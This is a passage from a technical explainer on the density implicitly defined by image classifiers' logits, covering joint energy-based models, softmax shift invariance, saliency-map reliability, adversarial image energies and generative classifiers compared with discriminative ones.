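Here ∇ log p(x) is the slope of the log density with respect to each pixel, α is the step size, and ε is random noise with variance α. The slope moves the image towards regions of higher density, and the noise keeps it from settling on the nearest peak. If the steps shrink on a suitable schedule, the images eventually follow the model's distribution.

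Waiting for that would have taken too long, so Grathwohl and colleagues took only 20 steps per training update, usually continuing from a stored sample. They set α to 2. With that value, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which would swamp pixel values that run from −1 to 1, so they used 0.01. These choices biased the sampler, so samples that had run for only a few steps nearly always looked like frogs, and samples that had run for a long time looked like cars.

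The bias is one reason they split the objective into p(y|x) and p(x), since p(y|x) can be computed exactly and only p(x) depends on the sampler. When they split it into p(y) and p(x|y) instead, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 30.1 per cent. As with the language models of Kasa and colleagues, two ways of writing the same joint distribution led to very different classifiers.

With the better split, the joint model classified 92.9 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 95.8 per cent for a plain classifier. Its samples had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 38.4, while specialised generators of the time scored about 25. FID compares generated and real images by the statistics of their features in another network, and lower is better. Most of the lost accuracy came from removing batch normalisation, a component that rescales activations using the other images in the batch. That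 change alone raised the error from 4.2 to 6.4 per cent, and learning the density added roughly another 0.7 points.

*Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves on these figures, reporting an FID of 9.12 on CIFAR-10 with 91.92 per cent accuracy, and an FID of 3.29 on ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels. The joint model is also useful as a research tool because the weights of its two terms can be changed. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses it to vary the mixture of goals within one architecture, which is the subject of the next section.

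### What cross-entropy leaves open

The joint model learned p(x) because its makers added a training term for it, but the claim about every standard classifier concerns networks trained without that term.

If we add 10 to both logits in the earlier example, 2 and 0 become 12 and 10, and the first class still has a probability of 0.88. But the log-sum-exp rises from 2.13 to 12.13, so the implicit density of the image is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times higher. Softmax is shift-invariant, meaning that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. That amount can differ from image to image, because adding any function g(x) to all the logits multiplies every exponential in the numerator and denominator of the softmax formula by exp(g(x)), which cancels.

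The two bear worlds from the first section differ by such a shift. If the logits are the logarithms of the joint probabilities, moving from World 1 to World 2 adds log 1.8 to both logits for a small image and log 0.2 to both for a large one. The classifier outputs 0.8 and 0.2 in both worlds.

A shift can in fact produce any density at all. Pick a density q(x) and add

g(x) = log q(x) − log Σ exp(f(x)[y])

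to every logit. The log-sum-exp of the new logits is log q(x), so the implicit density is now q. A classifier of cats and dogs could hold a perfect density of photographs or one that peaks at television static, and it would give the same answer to every picture. Cross-entropy depends on the logits only through p(y|x), so it is the same for all these versions.

Grathwohl and colleagues describe the shift as an extra degree of freedom in the logits, which their joint training uses. Standard classifier training doesn't use it, so the "hidden" model is a formula that returns a value for every image, but those values were never fitted to images. In Minka's terms, reading a density from the logits uses θ, which was fitted only to the labels, when it should use θ′. This is the same mistake as taking the "two thirds" in the doubled-column example for the real share of teddies with small images.

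If cross-entropy doesn't fix the implicit density, the architecture, the optimiser and any regularisation have to. Part of their effect can be worked out. For each training image, cross-entropy raises the correct logit and lowers the others, and these pushes add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common regulariser that shrinks all weights a little at every step, pulls the sum towards zero. If it gets there, the logits of every image also add up to zero, and a little algebra gives

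log Σ exp(f(x)[y]) = −(average over classes of log p(y|x))

In such a network the implicit density depends only on the class probabilities. It is lowest when the classifier gives every class the same probability, and rises as some classes become very improbable. Someone who used it as a model of photographs would actually be measuring the classifier's confidence. How closely a real network fits this description depends on how it was trained. For instance, the optimiser Adam rescales each weight's update separately, so the updates no longer have to cancel out.

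### Four networks with different densities

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested how far the implicit density can vary independently of the classification. They trained versions of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They worked with the density of images within a class, p(x|y). If all classes are equally common, log p(x|y) equals the logit of class y plus a constant, so the logit and the log density have the same slope, which does not depend on Z.

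The first network was a plain classifier. For the second, they added score-matching, a method the statistician Aapo Hyvärinen published in 2005. It trains a model so that the slope of its log density matches the slope for the real data. The real slope is unknown, but Hyvärinen proved that one can instead minimise the curvature of the model's log density (the sum of its second derivatives) plus half its squared slope, both computed at the real data points. This favours a density in which real images sit on peaks, where the slope is zero and the surface curves downwards on all sides.

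Computing the curvature exactly is slow for an input with thousands of pixel values. Srinivas and Fleuret estimated it by adding a little random noise to an image and measuring how much the logit changed, which takes only one extra pass through the network. They also penalised extreme curvature, because without a constraint the method places an infinitely narrow spike on each training image.

The third network was trained with the reverse method, anti-score-matching, which rewards upward curvature up to a limit and so tends to put real images in dips. The fourth was trained with gradient-norm regularisation, which penalises only the squared slope of the logit, one of the two terms in the score-matching objective.

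Srinivas and Fleuret checked the densities in two ways. First, they added noise to real images and computed the ratio of each noisy image's density to the original's. A good model of photographs should give noisy pictures a lower density, but the plain network gave them a higher one. The density rose even more steeply for the reversed network, while the other two networks improved on the plain one. The ratios were averaged over the dataset, which exaggerates increases, since a doubling and a halving average to 1.25 rather than 1. A minority of images may therefore account for part of the plain network's result, though this wouldn't easily explain the differences between the networks.

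The other check was the GAN-test, named after a type of image generator. It started from random pixels and changed them step by step to raise the classifier's logit for a chosen class. A separately trained classifier then labeled the resulting images, and the score is the percentage it assigned to the chosen class.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | GAN-test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78.01 | 59.47 |
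| Score-matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |
| Anti-score-matching | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Gradient-norm regularisation | 76.60 | 80.07 |

More accurate networks don't necessarily have better density models. The reversed network was 2.7 points more accurate than the score-matched one, but its GAN-test score was less than a quarter as high. The plain network was the most accurate of the four but came third on the GAN-test. Srinivas and Fleuret also tried 20 combinations of settings for score-matching. Two of the resulting networks had similar accuracies, 71.37 and 72.34 per cent, but GAN-test scores of 40.72 and 73.39. Another scored 85.64 on the GAN-test with an accuracy of 75.37 per cent, so a network can get a better score without losing six points of accuracy.

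The plain network scored 59.47 per cent on the GAN-test, where guessing among 100 classes would give about 1 per cent, so it may show emergent capture. Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture that ordinary training accidentally brings the implicit density closer to the real one, perhaps because the usual optimiser acts as a mild gradient-norm regulariser, but they leave the question open. The GAN-test can't settle it because a classifier labels the generated images, and it can recognise whatever separates a leopard from a tiger in a picture that looks like neither. Srinivas and Fleuret say that none of the generated images were realistic. The noise test, which compares real images with unrealistic ones directly, gave evidence against emergent capture in the plain network.

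They were also surprised that gradient-norm regularisation, which was not designed to train a density model, beat score-matching on the GAN-test. Gradient ascent may pick up less noise in a network with small gradients. If so, the GAN-test measures smoothness as well as density.

### What a saliency map describes

Adding the same function g(x) to all the logits matters most to people who try to explain a classifier's decisions. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to the answer. Many methods compute it from the slope of the winning class's logit with respect to each pixel, assuming that a steep slope means an important pixel. But adding g(x) to the logits adds the slope of g to the map, so a suitable g can draw almost any pattern there without changing any classification. Strictly, then, the map describes the implicit density p(x|y), and the classification may not depend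 on the pixels it marks.

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this on VGG19, an older network trained on ImageNet photographs. They summed the activations at the top-left position of its last pooling layer, multiplied the total by ten and added the result to every logit. The outputs stayed the same. They then ran Grad-CAM, a widely used method that produces a heatmap from the slope of a class score at a late layer of the network. The heatmap for "soccer ball" covered the ball on the original network but the top-left corner of the picture on the altered one. The heatmaps for a maze and a dog also moved to that corner. Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because it has no effect on the loss. Lerma and Lucas suggest that someone with access to a repository of models could use the trick to undermine confidence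 in one of them.

A deliberate alteration shows what is possible but not how common it is. If a network's logits add up to zero, the class probabilities determine each logit, so no free function is left and the logit's slope does describe the classification. Srinivas and Fleuret provide some evidence from ordinary networks.

Srinivas and Fleuret used a standard test of saliency maps, which deletes the pixels that a map ranks as least important and measures the effect, which should be small if the map is good. Researchers often measure the effect by the change in the logit. On the density reading, that change is the log of the ratio between the densities of the altered and the original image, so the test would use the implicit density to evaluate a map of that same density. They recommend measuring the change in accuracy or in the class probabilities instead.

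Measured by accuracy, the maps from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks did best and those from the reversed network did worst. The score-matched and gradient-norm networks might only have coped better with missing pixels, so the researchers used the maps from all four networks to delete pixels from images and showed those images to the plain network. The maps from the score-matched and gradient-norm networks still did better than the plain network's own. This is odd if a map describes the decisions of the network it came from. It makes more sense if the maps describe the photographs, for instance by showing which pixels belong to the object, and networks with better densities produce better maps.

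Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients. For those who can't, they recommend using only networks trained with score-matching or gradient-norm regularisation. The gradient maps will then at least give a more reliable picture of the data, even if they aren't directly about the classifier.

There is also a simpler repair, which is to take the slope of the probability instead of the logit. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compare the two. In the notation used here, the slope of the probability is

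∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) × (∇f(x)[y] − Σ p(y′|x) ∇f(x)[y′])

Adding g(x) to all the logits adds ∇g to the first term in the brackets and, because the probabilities sum to 1, also to the weighted average subtracted from it. The two additions cancel, so the slope after softmax doesn't change. Lerma and Lucas therefore favour this slope in general.

Lerma and Lucas make an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM. When a network is almost certain of a class, the two terms in the brackets are almost equal, so the slope is close to zero and the map can fade. This affects methods that add up slopes along a path of images, from a neutral starting image to the real one, less. Lerma and Lucas also tried the logarithm of the probability and mostly saw no difference, as expected for confident predictions, since its slope is ∇p(y|x) divided by p(y|x), which is then close to 1. Another option is the difference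 between two logits. The shift cancels there as well, and the slope doesn't fade, but the map then explains only why the network scored one class above one particular rival.

None of these repairs makes slopes fully trustworthy. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret consider adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to a network's loss. The ripple changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the slope for each pixel by as much as m × ε. If ε is 0.001 and m is 10,000, the loss barely changes, while the slope can change by 10.

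### Energies of attacked photographs

More recent work has measured the energies of trained classifiers directly, often on adversarial images, which are photographs that an algorithm has changed too faintly for people to notice in order to make the classifier go wrong. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer and a targeted attack for a particular one. *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models* (Beadini and Masi) found that untargeted adversarial images are very likely under the implicit density. *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that these images have lower energy than the original photographs, and found that images from targeted attacks have higher energy. *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (Mirza, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) extended the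 comparison to ten attacks on standard CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, and found that different attacks shifted the energies in different ways.

The formula for the loss goes some way towards explaining this. For an image with correct label y, cross-entropy is

log Σ exp(f(x)[y′]) − f(x)[y]

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to make this expression large, and can do so partly by raising the log-sum-exp, which raises the implicit density. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the same expression small for a chosen wrong label, and lowering the log-sum-exp helps. Whether the density rises or falls therefore seems to depend more on what the attacker optimised than on anything about photographs. A faint pattern computed to fool a network doesn't make a picture more typical, so an implicit density that rises when the pattern is added is a poor model of images.

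*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial images as lying in regions of high energy and low density. Despite the apparent conflict, this description and these findings can both be true of the same image, because the paper plots joint energies, −f(x)[y], with the correct label filled in. If an attack changes a cat photograph's logits from 5 to 3 for "cat" and from 1 to 12 for "dog", the joint energy for "cat" rises from −5 to −3, while the energy of the image alone falls from about −5 to −12.

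Jiang and colleagues measured the average energy gap between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images in three networks. The gap was 10.18 in a standard classifier, which was 0.06 per cent accurate on attacked images, and 5.93 in the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues, which was 7.28 per cent accurate. In a network that had undergone adversarial training, in which engineers show the network attacked images with their correct labels, the gap was 1.46 and the accuracy 55.08 per cent. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) had already found that adversarial training flattens the energy around real data. This training changes the implicit density even though its objective is still p(y|x). Some adversarially trained networks can also generate images, as a later section describes.

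### How well joint training fixes the density

Adding a term for p(x) only partly removes the freedom that cross-entropy leaves, though it should remove all of it. Grathwohl and colleagues tested whether their CIFAR-10 model gave CIFAR-10 photographs a higher density than pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN. It did so for 67 per cent of randomly chosen pairs, where chance would be 50 per cent. The plain classifier's confidence in its top class was higher for the CIFAR-10 photograph in 93 per cent of such pairs.

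Knopov (2026), in *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation…*, repeated the original training twice, changing only the random seed. The accuracies, 92.88 and 92.45 per cent, were close to the published figure, but the density was unstable:

| First run, passes through the training data | Accuracy (%) | Photograph denser than house number (% of pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 92.08 | 41.8 |
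| 105 | 92.88 | 56.8 |
| 115 | 92.49 | 49.7 |

In the second run, the last column rose steadily over the later stages and reached 60.8 per cent. Grathwohl and colleagues had written that their model consistently gives familiar data a higher density, but Knopov concludes that whether it does depends on the seed. Both runs later collapsed, as did two more with a different sampler, and Grathwohl and colleagues had encountered the same instability. Although there were only two runs, they show that networks with nearly the same accuracy, trained on the same joint objective, can differ in which of two datasets they give the higher density.

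Some researchers use the energy without treating it as a density. Knopov mentions a detector of unfamiliar inputs that scores images by the log-sum-exp of an ordinary classifier's logits; its designers deliberately make no claim about p(x). *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) also applies the energy reading to standard classifiers, dividing the logits by an added temperature. These uses are judged by how well they work on a given network, so the shift is less of an objection to them. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) notes that researchers have developed and tested joint models almost exclusively on images.

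Yin and colleagues removed the instability by training the network to tell real photographs from other images that an algorithm has altered to lower their energy, instead of training it to estimate the density of each region. They show that, at the optimum, the logits of a real photograph equal log p(y|x). The class probabilities sum to 1, so the log-sum-exp of the logits is log 1, or zero, for every real photograph. The network separates possible images from impossible ones but doesn't represent which possible images are common. If it were trained on the bears in World 2, where nine images in ten are small, it would give small and large images the same density, and its joint distribution would be the table for World 1.

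## One network trained with different mixtures of the two goals

A researcher can change a network's goal and nothing else by changing how much p(y|x) and p(x) count in training the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues. Comparisons between "generative" and "discriminative" networks rarely isolate the goal this way. In 2021, for instance, Storrs and colleagues found that a generative network trained without labels predicted people's judgments of gloss better than a classifier trained with them. But the generative network was a PixelVAE, a type of variational autoencoder, and the classifier was a ResNet, so they differed in architecture as well as in goal. Other studies compare a large image generator with a much smaller classifier, or with one trained on different images. Any of these differences could produce a result that researchers credit to the goal.

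### Eleven settings of one weight

Chang Ortega and colleagues tried to isolate the goal in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*. They trained 11 versions of a joint model, with a weight α that ran from 0 (only p(y|x)) to 1 (only p(x)) in steps of 0.1. Training maximises

α × r × [average log p(x)] + (1 − α) × [average log p(y|x)]

The factor r keeps one term from dominating the other. Each term has a gradient, whose direction is the way the term pushes the network's weights and whose length is the strength of the push. At each step, r is the length of the p(y|x) gradient divided by the length of the p(x) gradient. If the lengths are 2 and 200, r is 0.01, and at α = 0.5 both terms push with a strength of 1.

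In principle, the same distribution is optimal for every α strictly between 0 and 1. With unlimited data, the true p(x) maximises the first term and the true p(y|x) maximises the second. A joint model can represent both, so a perfectly flexible and perfectly trained network would learn the true joint distribution whether α was 0.3 or 0.8. Differences between these settings therefore show how a limited network trades one term against the other.

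Chang Ortega and colleagues trained one series on ImageNet photographs, one on CIFAR-10 and one on computer-rendered surfaces, with slightly different sizes of the same architecture. They then compared the networks with people in six ways:

| What people did | How the networks were compared with them | Best α |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the parts of a photograph that help to recognise the object | Correlation with the network's saliency map | 0.3 |
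| Rated how glossy a surface looks | Correlation with the average rating | 0.5 |
| Named objects in distorted photographs | Error consistency | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Named objects whose shape and texture conflict | Shape bias | about 0.5–0.6 |
| Judged how similar two image patches look | Agreement with people's choices | 0.6 |
| Gave differing labels to ambiguous photographs | Match between the network's probabilities and the spread of labels | 0.8 |

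Error consistency measures whether a network and a person fail on the same pictures, after correcting for chance. If both are right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right on 64 per cent of pictures and both wrong on 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, the score is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Shape bias is measured with pictures whose shape and texture conflict, such as a bottle with the texture of a bear. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People score about 96 per cent.

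### Gloss judgments with the architecture held fixed

In the gloss experiment, Chang Ortega and colleagues revisited a finding by Storrs and colleagues, using the images from that earlier study. They trained the networks on 8,000 rendered images of bumpy surfaces that varied in relief, colour, lighting and gloss, each labelled as high or low gloss. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's internal features and used an image's distance from the classifier's boundary as a gloss rating. They compared these ratings with those that 20 people had given to 50 other surfaces.

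With the architecture fixed, the purely discriminative network matched people better than the purely generative one, the reverse of what Storrs and colleagues had found with two different architectures. A small generative contribution improved the match, and the network at α = 0.5 did better than both the PixelVAE and the ResNet. The joint model still did better than the PixelVAE when the two were about the same size (37 and 40 million parameters).

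This undermines the earlier argument for generative learning, but it doesn't establish that generative learning is worse for gloss. The α = 1 network is one kind of generative model, trained with short runs of Langevin sampling, which earlier work found biased and unstable. A PixelVAE learns p(x) differently. The α = 0 network was also trained directly on gloss labels, an obvious advantage in a test of gloss.

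### Are mixtures always more human-like?

Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude from the six comparisons that human-like vision requires a balance of the two goals. The design explains part of this pattern. At α = 1 the objective doesn't include the labels, so the network never learns which output stands for which class and can't name objects. Its poor results on ambiguous photographs, distorted photographs and conflicting shapes are therefore not evidence about generative learning. The gloss and patch-similarity tests are fairer because they use the network's internal features, and on those tests intermediate mixtures did better than both extremes.

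The saliency test may be unfair to the networks at both extremes, α = 1 and α = 0. According to the paper's appendix, the maps are computed from the gradient of the network's energy. At α = 1, that energy contains no information about the classes. At α = 0, training with cross-entropy doesn't determine the energy, so the discriminative network's fragmented maps may not show how it recognises objects.

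The result for shape and texture depends on the definition of "human-like". Shape bias alone would favour a highly generative network, because it rose steadily with α. Chang Ortega and colleagues reported a lower optimum because they measured each network's distance from people on a plot that also included accuracy.

An intermediate setting could also easily score best by chance, because nine of the 11 settings are intermediate. If α had no effect and the scores were independent noise, an intermediate setting would score best in all six tests with probability (9/11)⁶, or about 30 per cent. The scores don't look like pure noise, since several change smoothly with α. But most of the series had only two or three random seeds, so the exact optima are uncertain.

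Four of the six tests used the ImageNet networks, which were trained on compressed versions of photographs instead of pixels. A pretrained autoencoder compressed the photographs to save computation, so even the "purely discriminative" network relied on a component trained to reconstruct images. All 11 networks shared the autoencoder, so it can't explain the differences between them, and its features alone matched people less well than the mixed networks did. A classifier trained on pixels was also about as accurate as the α = 0 network. These results don't show that the best α would be the same without the autoencoder.

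Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest why the optima differ. People may look for features that separate categories, which would favour a low α on the saliency test. Their uncertainty may reflect how unusual an image is, which would favour a high α. Chang Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that they devised these explanations after seeing the results. Testing them would require predicting the best α for a new task in advance.

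The experiment better supports the more modest conclusion that adding p(x) to a classifier's goal changes what the network encodes. In the gloss series, probes read surface relief and lighting best from networks trained with intermediate mixtures of the two goals, although the labels recorded only gloss. In the ImageNet series, Chang Ortega and colleagues used Langevin sampling to move pictures with conflicting shape and texture towards higher density before classifying them. This increased the share of shape answers in the more generative networks (α of 0.3 and above), whose density had come to favour coherent shapes, but had almost no effect at α = 0.

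### Image generators as classifiers

Researchers can also get a classifier from a network trained only to generate images. A text-to-image generator represents p(x|y), the distribution of images given a description. To classify an image, the user supplies a prior over the classes and combines it with this likelihood using Bayes' rule. If all classes are equally common, this reduces to choosing the description under which the image is most probable.

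Many generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. Their errors can be used to approximate p(x|y), which they don't return directly. To classify a photograph, the researcher adds random noise to it and has the network restore it once for each description, such as "a bad photo of a dog". The error is the squared difference between the restored and original pictures. Under a normal distribution centred on the restored picture, the log-likelihood falls in proportion to this error, so a smaller error means a more probable picture. The researcher repeats the procedure with different amounts of noise, takes a weighted average of the errors for each description, and picks the description with the lowest average. With 16 classes, each noisy copy requires 16 passes through the network.

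*Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) used three image generators as classifiers. Two were diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. The third, Parti, generates a picture piece by piece, so computing the likelihood takes a single pass per class. The paper compared the three models with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted or stylised images. All three had a shape bias above 90 per cent, against 21 per cent for a standard ResNet-50 and 87 per cent for the best discriminative network, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters. Imagen also had the highest error consistency with people.

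The difference in shape bias may not come from the generative goal, because the networks also differed in size, resolution, training data and language encoder, as Jaini and colleagues note. The number of prompts also mattered. CLIP, a discriminative network that matches pictures with captions, had a shape bias of 57 per cent when it averaged over 80 prompts for each class and 80 per cent with a single prompt. Jaini and colleagues tested the generators with a single prompt.

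Jaini and colleagues suspected that the noise in diffusion training teaches a network to ignore fine texture. They trained a ResNet-50 as an ordinary classifier, adding this kind of noise to the images in both training and testing. Its shape bias rose from 21 to 78 per cent without any generative goal. But its accuracy fell from 56 to 43 per cent and its error consistency with people fell from 0.21 to 0.18, so a network can rely more on shape while its mistakes become less like people's.

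### The effect of blurring

Imagen's base network works with pictures of only 64 × 64 pixels, so the test images had to shrink from 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as a blur does. Engineers call this low-pass filtering, because it lets through only the coarse patterns. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, tested whether it could explain Imagen's results. They took a large CLIP network and, without retraining it, either shrank the test images to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged them again or blurred them. The table combines their results with those of Jaini and colleagues:

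| | Shape bias | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Parti | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, images shrunk | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| CLIP, images blurred | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Shrinking the images gave CLIP most of Imagen's shape bias and raised its error consistency above Imagen's. Wolff and colleagues say that the resizing largely explains Imagen's human-like behaviour, but they showed only that low resolution is enough to produce such behaviour in another network. They didn't test whether Imagen would lose its advantage at a higher resolution. The resizing also doesn't explain the strong shape bias of Stable Diffusion and Parti, which took images of 512 × 512 and 256 × 256 pixels. Those two models had no similar advantage in error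 consistency, where they did no better than unfiltered CLIP.

The blur may work because the people in these experiments saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Human vision is less sensitive to fine detail in such brief displays, and the best blur roughly matched the measured loss of sensitivity. The blur probably also helps by reducing CLIP's accuracy from 78 per cent to 72, the same as people's, because a network that makes almost no errors can't share many errors with people.

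Blurring the test images raised CLIP's shape bias from 0.60 to 0.96. Blurring doesn't change the network's weights, so the network still contains the same information, and its goal is still discriminative. A strong shape bias therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is generative.

### Do generative classifiers avoid shortcuts?

A shortcut is a feature that usually goes with the right answer in the training data but isn't necessarily connected to it. In CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, very few men are blond, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can do well by using the person's sex as a cue. A discriminative network may stop improving once the shortcut works for most examples. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) argue in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that a network trained on p(x|y) has to learn more than the shortcut, because it has to account for everything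 in the input.

They trained diffusion models on four image datasets and a next-word predictor on one dataset of online comments, all from scratch, then used them as classifiers through Bayes' rule. The hard cases in the table are either the group with the lowest accuracy, such as blond men, or data from a new source, such as a hospital that supplied no training images. "Best alternative" is the highest score among three discriminative methods designed to reduce such failures.

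| Task | Overall: plain classifier (%) | Overall: generative (%) | Hard cases: plain classifier (%) | Hard cases: best alternative (%) | Hard cases: generative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (type of bird) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides) | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
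| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on the hard cases in every row, although its lead on CelebA was only half a point. For images, the diffusion model had 395 million parameters, while the smallest discriminative network had 26 million. Li and colleagues tried larger discriminative networks, which didn't help, but the generative and discriminative architectures still differed.

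The comparison on comments was better controlled. Li and colleagues trained one architecture in three ways and measured accuracy on the hardest group. Training on p(y|x) alone gave 35.7 per cent. Putting the label after the text, which adds p(x) to the goal, gave 35.4 per cent, and putting it before the text gave 61.4 per cent. Adding p(x) alone did not improve accuracy, but the order of label and text mattered, as in the earlier transformer experiments.

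Part of the gain on comments may simply come from how the label-first classifier weights the two classes. As described, it compares only the likelihoods, which treats toxic and harmless comments as equally common. Toxic comments are rarer, so this makes the classifier label more comments as toxic. That would lower overall accuracy but raise accuracy on toxic comments in the hardest groups. One of the discriminative alternatives, which sampled both classes equally often, reached 58.1 per cent on the hardest group and kept its overall accuracy at 90.1 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent overall for the generative classifier.

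In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same comments. Their label-first network did worse than a discriminative one on the hardest group at every size they tried, and the smallest version got none of that group right. Networks with the label at the end reached 52.9 and 54.0 per cent at the two larger sizes. The two teams used different networks and training settings, and Kasa and colleagues used a single random seed for their language experiments. Nobody has shown which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

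The teams also disagree about artificial data. Li and colleagues made a dataset with one reliable feature, a shortcut that was right 90 per cent of the time, and many irrelevant features. They compared logistic regression with linear discriminant analysis, which describes each class as a normal distribution with a shared covariance. The generative method barely used the shortcut after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression relied on it until trained on thousands. But when they made the reliable feature noisier, raising its standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and hard cases.

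Kasa and colleagues object that discriminant analysis has an exact solution that suits normally distributed data, so the comparison changes the fitting method as well as the goal. They instead trained two small networks by gradient descent, one on p(y|x) with 17,410 parameters and one on p(x|y) with 18,440. The discriminative network did better overall and in the worst group at every size of training set. They attribute this to the generative model learning the shortcut as part of what a class looks like, then assigning a low likelihood to members of the class that lack it. Having to model the whole input, which Li and colleagues credit with preventing shortcuts, can help or hurt depending on how reliable the other features are and how well the model fits them.

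A diffusion classifier adds up errors over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compares Stable Diffusion 2, used as a classifier, with a CLIP network that has the same text encoder. Giving objects a background with a conflicting texture lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy from 91.4 to 72.4 per cent and CLIP's from 97.5 to 90.1. Large objects caused a similar problem in scenes with several objects, where the classifier had to reject a caption that named one of them wrongly. It rejected the wrong caption 95 per cent of the time when the error concerned the largest object, which the correct caption named first. When the error concerned a smaller object and the largest was named last, it did so 59 per cent of the time, against 77 per cent for CLIP. However, it gave one object the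 colour of its neighbour less often than CLIP did.

Training a network to model its inputs can also affect it in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In *The Hidden Cost of Modeling P(x)*, Makroo, Kasa and colleagues (2026) found that generative text classifiers were more vulnerable than discriminative ones to membership inference attacks, in which someone tries to find out whether a particular text was in a network's training data. A network trained to make its training texts probable can store information about individual texts, as well as about what such texts have in common.

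## Making and reconstructing pictures with classifiers

Jaini and colleagues used image generators as classifiers. Other researchers have done the reverse, making pictures with networks trained only to classify images or match them with captions. A recognisable picture from such a network may be evidence of emergent capture, depending on how the researchers got it. Reconstruction recovers a particular image from the activations it caused. Synthesis searches for any image that scores highly for a class or caption. Sampling draws images so that each kind appears as often as it does in the data.

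In the bear example, only sampling requires the distribution of the data; reconstruction and search do not. A program that copies every pixel into memory can reconstruct any picture without information about how common it is. A program that searches for the image most likely to show a teddy always returns a small one in both World 1 and World 2. A sampler has to return small images half the time in World 1 and 90% of the time in World 2.

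### A classifier that keeps the whole image

Many researchers believed that classifiers succeed by gradually discarding whatever doesn't matter to the answer. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, tested this by building a classifier that can't discard any information until its last step.

Each block of the network splits its input into two halves, a and b. It passes b on unchanged and replaces a with a + F(b), where F is a small stack of trained layers. Computing F(b) again and subtracting it undoes the block. Suppose a is 3, b is 5 and F squares its input. The block outputs 5 and 28, and subtracting 5² from 28 gives back the 3. This works even though squaring can't be undone, since −5 has the same square as 5. The halves swap roles from block to block, so both get processed. Classifiers usually shrink the height and width of the image, and i-RevNet does so by moving neighbouring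 values into separate channels instead of dropping some of them. It loses information only after the last block, when it averages the activations over all positions and computes the class scores.

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, an i-RevNet with 181 million parameters got 24.7 per cent of its first guesses wrong, the same error rate as an ordinary ResNet with 26 million parameters. An i-RevNet with 29 million parameters got 26.7 per cent wrong. A good classifier therefore doesn't have to discard information, although keeping it required a larger network or somewhat lower accuracy. The layers rearranged the information so that the class was easier to identify. In a test with 100 of the classes, a linear classifier could identify the class more accurately from each successive stage, and about 200 directions in the final activations were enough for nearly full accuracy.

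Jacobsen and colleagues also measured the network's average relative error in reconstructing its inputs, which was three millionths for ImageNet photographs and five millionths for 10,000 images of random noise. Since the network reconstructs both almost equally well, its accuracy doesn't show that it has learned which of them occurs in the world. The subtraction also works whatever the weights in F are, so an untrained i-RevNet could reconstruct photographs too.

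To be generative, such a network would also need a distribution over its final activations. One could then draw activations from that distribution and run the network backwards to get images. Related invertible networks such as Real NVP work roughly this way, but i-RevNet's training does not fit such a distribution. When Jacobsen and colleagues chose activations on a straight line between those of two images and ran the network backwards, the resulting pictures were noisy but mostly recognisable.

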